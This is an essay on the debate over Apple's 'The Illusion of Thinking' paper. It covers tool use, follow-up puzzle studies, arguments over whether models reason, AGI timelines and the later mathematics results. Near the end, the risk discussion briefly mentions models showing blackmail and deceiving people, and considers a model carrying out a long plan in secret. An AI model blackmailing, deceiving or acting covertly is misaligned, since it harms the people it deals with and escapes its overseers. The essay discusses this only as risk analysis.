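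These findings come from three ChatGPT conversations, so the contrast between the two models may be due to chance. The 20-pair puzzle also doesn't show that a model needs tools to go beyond Apple's collapse point. The simple shuttle solves it in 37 crossings, and Gemini solved the same kind of puzzle with 100 pairs and no tools. The five-pair puzzle is better evidence, because o4-mini failed it without Python but solved it with Python.

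### Whether tool use counts as reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study the models' reasoning, not to obtain correct answers. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model can produce one without understanding the problem. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in a maths exam when software could do it. They argue that tools make AI systems more helpful and raise their scores, but do not improve their reasoning. They accept that tool use becomes valuable when the model has to develop a program because none is known.

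For Tower of Hanoi, Song and colleagues' results support this reply. All four models, including the two ordinary ones, wrote a working program every time, so the test could not distinguish a model that reasons well from one that recalls a textbook exercise.

On Blocks World, by contrast, both reasoning models wrote a working program in all five attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 did so once and the ordinary Qwen 3 twice. Five attempts is a small sample, but the gap is large and appears in both pairs of models. Apple's claim that tool use "would tell us nothing" about problem understanding is therefore too strong. The scores also don't fully support Song and colleagues' claim that reasoning models with tools beat ordinary ones at every level of difficulty, because the two kinds tied on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping when they used Python.

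Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out steps in sequence could be expected to write complex code. The reruns suggest that a model can write working code for a task even when it cannot reliably carry out the steps itself. DeepSeek-R1 failed every nine-disk puzzle when it had to list the moves, but solved every one when it could write a program. The program was simple, however, so the result does not show whether the same is true of complex code.

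The exam comparison also has a weakness. A teacher who bans software wants to see whether the student understands integration, and a few problems are enough to find out. Listing 1,023 moves mostly tests whether someone can apply a method repeatedly without making a mistake. A model that lacks this ability will fail at some tasks, but the ability is different from understanding the puzzle.

A model's success with Python does not change Apple's measurements of unaided models, because the interpreter does the part of the work that the model had failed to do. It shows what the model and interpreter can do together. Khan and colleagues go too far when they attribute the collapse only to a handicap imposed by the interface rather than to a limit of machine reasoning, because reasoning models also carry out a chain of steps in text before they answer.

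### New puzzles and newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested for a similar collapse in other tasks. Neither used Apple's puzzles, so they do not show whether newer models would still fail at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) invented a puzzle for which models were unlikely to have a ready-made program. So their paper, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, came close to testing the case in which Apple's researchers accept that tools matter. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.)

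The puzzle is to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term has a switch and three of 12 input bits, and it equals 1 only if the switch and all three bits are 1. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of its terms equal 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and has to name the three bits in the next term. It works out what the known terms contribute to each output and removes that, which leaves the value of the new term. It then looks for the three bits that are 1 in every example where the new term is 1. There are 220 possible answers, so a guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

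Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms "depth". They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at three depths, and the table shows the number of correct answers out of the number of attempts.

| Depth | Sol alone | Opus alone | Sol with code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 0/100 | 44/46 | 49/50 |

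Server errors ended four more of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255. Even if these count as failures, Sol scored 88% with code, compared with 1% without it.

Koplow and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from writing the code or from running it. They let two small Qwen 3 reasoning models solve one step with code, then gave the models the next step with the working program still in view but no way to run it. Accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, about the level of guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not help.

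Koplow and colleagues describe the result as a collapse in reasoning about unfamiliar problems. But greater depth also requires far more calculation within a single step. At depth 127, about half of the known terms are switched on in each example, so a model that uses all 32 examples has to evaluate roughly 2,000 terms before it can look for the new one. The collapse therefore looks much like the one in Tower of Hanoi, where models can follow the method on a small problem but cannot carry it out by hand on a large one. This weakness persisted in much stronger models than those Apple tested, even though the same models could write the program they needed.

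In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 kinds of grid-based logic puzzle, similar to Sudoku. The answer is a completed grid instead of a list of moves, so a model does not have to write out hundreds of steps in its final answer. They used five puzzles of each kind at each of four difficulty levels, or 105 per level. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 83.8% at the easiest level, 69.5% and 58.1% at the middle two, and 5.7% at the hardest. Three open models, Qwen 3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, solved between 69.5% and 77.1% at the easiest level and at most 1% at the hardest.

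Accuracy can therefore fall steeply even when the answer is short. Solving these puzzles requires finding a chain of deductions, so the failures are harder to dismiss as slips in writing out the steps of a known procedure. Some may still be execution errors, because one wrong deduction early on can make the final grid wrong.

The reasoning text grew longer on harder puzzles instead of shrinking as it had in Apple's tests. GPT-5 used about 4,200 tokens per puzzle at the easiest level and 19,900 at the hardest, while Kimi K2 went from 10,600 to 61,300. Berdoz and colleagues also split the open models' reasoning on one kind of puzzle into separate claims and traced which ones led to the solution. Longer texts mostly contained more checking rather than more steps towards the answer. The drop in token use that Apple called a limit on "reasoning effort" is therefore not a general sign that a puzzle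 has become too hard, and a high token count does not reliably measure how much useful reasoning a model has done.

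## What did people use the result to argue?

Much of the public argument over *The Illusion of Thinking* went beyond puzzles. Some commentators concluded from the accuracy collapse that language models do not reason. Some also concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is a long way off. Hardly anyone argued that AI therefore poses little risk.

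### From collapse to "models do not reason"

Within days of the paper's release, MacRumors wrote that reasoning models rely on "sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine reasoning capabilities" (*Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC*, 2025). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued this view most fully in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published the same month.

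Marcus argues that neural networks generalise within the range of their training examples and tend to fail outside it. In a 1998 paper he showed such failures in early networks on simple maths and sentence prediction. In a 1999 experiment, seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the networks of the time could not. Developers hoped that longer reasoning would overcome the weakness, and Marcus takes the collapse as evidence that it has not. He finds it "truly embarrassing" that models cannot reliably solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, solved by computer in 1957. In a follow-up post, Marcus accepts that networks now handle unfamiliar problems somewhat better than in 1998, but he still calls generalising beyond the training examples the core challenge.

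The argument from unfamiliarity fits River Crossing better than Tower of Hanoi. Chan found that models did better at River Crossing under its familiar names, so unfamiliarity does seem to matter there. But Marcus himself points out that code for solving Tower of Hanoi is freely available on the web, so the models failed to carry out a method they had learned. The argument also risks being circular. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they may infer from a model's failure that a problem was unfamiliar, and then use the unfamiliarity to explain the failure.

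Marcus also draws on the work of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. Kambhampati's group had found that OpenAI's o1 did worse as problems grew, and Marcus cited this result alongside GSM-Symbolic in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*. More broadly, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling the text models write before answering "reasoning traces" encourages people to think it shows what the model is doing.

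John Pavlus describes some of the evidence in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an essay for Quanta Magazine. When Kambhampati's group replaced correct intermediate text with wrong or irrelevant text, performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A 2024 study from New York University found that strings of dots could replace a written chain of thought. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had little effect on their answers to maths questions.

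These findings also weaken a claim from Apple's side. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that the team had observed the models' "thoughts" and concluded that "their process is not logical and intelligent". But if the text is not a record of the process, muddled text cannot show that the process is muddled. A critic who dismisses the text when it looks sensible cannot consistently trust it when it looks confused. This objection does not affect the puzzle scores, because Apple's simulator calculated them from the final list of moves.

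Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reasoning". Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab published results similar to Apple's, told Pavlus that he wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whatever people call it. Apple directly measured this ability to execute an algorithm.

Other people use "reasoning" to mean an inner process like a person's. In *The Thinking Machines That Weren't*, an essay for the American Spectator, Dellinger contrasts a likely chain of words with the human experience of "working toward justified beliefs". A puzzle score can't show whether a model has such a process, because people, who do have one, still make mistakes on long puzzles that a ten-line program without one solves correctly.

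Chan thinks the important ability is finding a method that works. He objects to the assumption that a system either reasons or merely memorises. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians rely more on intuition than on formal proof. A learner may begin by memorising single examples, then pick up shallow rules of thumb and eventually deeper ones. Chan would therefore ask how well a model's rules of thumb carry over to the tasks people care about. He says he could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a script instead, as the models can.

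Chan takes the models' ability to explain and program the solution as a sign that they understand the puzzle. But the models may only be recalling a textbook program, so their working code for the puzzle that Koplow and colleagues invented is better evidence of understanding.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus answers the objection that people also fail at long puzzles. He agrees, but says that people build machines to do what they cannot, and that "calculators don't make arithmetical errors". He wants AGI to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable goal, but whether a model meets it is a different question from whether it can reason. If a person can fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and still be able to reason, the same failure does not show that a model cannot reason.

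Mirzadeh answers the same objection by saying that the models failed even when the prompt included the algorithm. Chan replies that the models had already learned the algorithm, so supplying it did not make the task easier. Marcus also says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can do Tower of Hanoi with practice. A commenter on Chan's essay points out that a child moving real disks has an easier job than someone who must write out the whole procedure from a verbal description.

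Marcus is more convincing when he answers the suggestion that bigger models might do better. He says nobody can know in advance how big is big enough. Someone who sees a model succeed with six disks may well trust it with eight, where it collapses. This practical warning holds whatever one thinks reasoning is.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought the paper got "way more attention than it warranted". He had only skimmed it, and saw it as a more thorough version of the trick questions people already used to expose weaknesses in language models. He suggested that the title had appealed to people who thought these models were overhyped. He was interested in whether models are useful now, not whether they lead to AGI. Marcus answered that he can challenge claims that AGI is imminent even if models are of some use. The two positions are compatible,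 but Willison's does not address the argument about AGI.

### From "do not reason" to "AGI is far off"

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus says that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He limits this claim to language models and leaves open the possibility that other forms of deep learning will succeed, especially ones that work well with symbols such as program code.

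The columnist Christopher Mims brought the argument to a wider audience in a Wall Street Journal piece, which Bownds (2025) reposted as *AI 'The Illusion of Thinking'*. Mims contrasted the paper with predictions by the heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman's claim that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence". He wrote that a growing number of researchers "aren't buying all that talk" and that, outside coding and mathematics, the latest models were improving more slowly than before. But he also quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who would not be surprised if developers soon overcame the limitations in practice. Tech Brew reported that Mollick told his own readers that people were "vastly" overstating the paper's conclusions.

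People who argue from a failure in 2025 that AGI is distant are assuming that the failure will last. Apple's experiments compared models at one moment, so they could not test whether it will. Chan places the paper in a 60-year line of claims about what neural networks can never do. He says a convincing case for such a limit would need a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend. It would also have to explain why the limit matters for the abilities that make people optimistic, such as writing code, and why further research won't remove it. He notes that GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers in 2020.

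People can have doubts about AGI without relying on the paper. Goedecke, for example, rejects Apple's argument but does not believe that language models are on the path to superintelligence.

Results over the next year and a half counted against the view that reasoning models were a dead end. In July 2025, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946.

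The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives roughly

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent shrinks towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, so their advantage over the grid keeps growing. According to OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, and outside mathematicians checked it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Understanding AI quotes in *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* (2026), called it the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself".

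On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several proof-checking programs.

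These results show that the collapse was not the limit of what reasoning models could achieve. Newer models may no longer collapse on Apple's puzzles, in which case the barrier was not fundamental. If they still do, it has not stopped them from doing research mathematics. Koplow and colleagues' tests suggest that some of the weakness remains, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed at long calculations when it could not run code.

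The results also undermine an argument Marcus made in 2025. He asked why anyone should expect a model that cannot reliably solve Tower of Hanoi to cope with military strategy or molecular biology. This assumes that a model that fails at an easy task will fail at every harder one, but there is now strong evidence from mathematics that what is easy for people and what is easy for models can differ greatly.

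Solving a research problem does not show that a model can execute reliably. Apple measured how often a model succeeded on each puzzle, whereas a research problem needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail. Marcus made this point about the Erdős result in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. OpenAI had not said how many prompts it tried, so outsiders had "a numerator but not a denominator" for its success rate.

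It is also unclear how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. In the same post, Marcus published an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who compared OpenAI to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight, because companies look for impressive results in maths and coding, where language models do best. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) similarly notes that many of AI's greatest successes in mathematics have come from problems posed by Paul Erdős.

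In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work over several months, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus likens the result to Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

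The comparison with Deep Blue is too strong, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the model that settled the Erdős problem was general-purpose. The model's success also did not depend on Lean, according to Pavlus's interview with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. But Marcus is right that mathematicians can check a proof far more conclusively than doctors can check a diagnosis. Developers still treat reliability as a separate problem. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple questions consistently across repeated attempts and slight changes of wording (iClarified, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, 2026).

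De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and understanding, which the AI proofs have not done. That is a serious complaint about the proofs' value to mathematicians, but it does not show that the model failed to find a method, since a correct argument can be unreadable.

Marcus's idea of AGI is a system that combines neural networks with conventional computation, and he counts models that solve the puzzles by writing code as a "huge vindication" of that approach. The collapse occurred in models working without code, so it is a poor guide to when a combined system might arrive.

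### From "AGI is far off" to "the risk is small"

Hardly anyone seems to defend this step outright. Mims comes closest when he jokes that, before readers get nervous about having been rude to Alexa, they should know that many researchers doubt the talk of superintelligence. But he ends by warning that one of AI's biggest dangers is that people overestimate it and rely on it too much. He mentions its use by the military and in schools, and notes that models have shown "antisocial tendencies" such as blackmail.

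Marcus also treats unreliability as dangerous. He would not entrust "global infrastructure or the future of humanity" to a system that cannot do arithmetic, and he doubts that anyone can make AI safe without making it reliable. Chan worries instead that critics will define AGI so strictly that they can dismiss other people's concerns without addressing them. A system that cannot multiply 13-digit numbers unaided might fail Marcus's definition but still be able to do research or persuade people.

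Few of the commonly discussed risks require a model to carry out hundreds of steps without an error or outside help. A model can deceive or blackmail someone with a short text, and a short program can do damage. An agent with access to a computer can keep notes, run code and try again after a mistake. The limit Apple found would matter more for a model that had to carry out a long plan in secret, without tools or a chance to recover if a mistake exposed it. Frequent errors increase the risk when people depend on a model's work without checking it.

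By 2026, some people were using the mathematics results to argue that AI is very dangerous. *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the Erdős proof in arguing for international restrictions on AI. It says that many leading experts expect the race between AI companies to end in human extinction.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, calling the Riemann proof a "coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. That uranium is not yet fit for a weapon, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

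Marcus's main reply to the mathematics results is that they depend on answers a computer can check. This does not rebut the argument, because Yudkowsky accepts that restriction and says that AI development falls within it. The disagreement is therefore about how much of AI research can be tested as clearly as a proof. Measuring whether a new model scores higher is easy, but judging whether a research direction is promising or a model is safe is much harder. The Riemann proof does not show how far automation could go without those judgements.

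### How people cite the paper in 2026

Pavlus, writing in July 2026, describes Apple's critique as prominent and credible, and asks how it can be consistent with the olympiad medals and the Erdős result. He borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it in 1976 for the habit of naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. In Pavlus's view, "reasoning" and "chain of thought" are convenient names of this kind, but they do not explain how the models work.

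In interviews, Kambhampati and Bubeck still disagree about the paper. Kambhampati believes that Apple exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer models have pushed it further out. He thinks that models mostly do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Bubeck calls Apple's results "wrong" and blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, though he adds that it would be interesting to revisit the results. But even if a training quirk explains why the older models collapsed, that would not make Apple's measurements of them wrong.

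Apple did not make its researchers available to Pavlus. Their revised abstract of November 2025 is slightly more cautious than the original. Apple's web page for *The Illusion of Thinking* says the findings raise "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but Shojaee and colleagues dropped "crucial" and "true" in the revision.

Marcus has continued to defend the paper, dismissing the replies to it as "weak sauce" in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. In his November 2026 post on the Riemann proof, he does not mention the paper and bases his argument on human guidance and the special tools available in mathematics.
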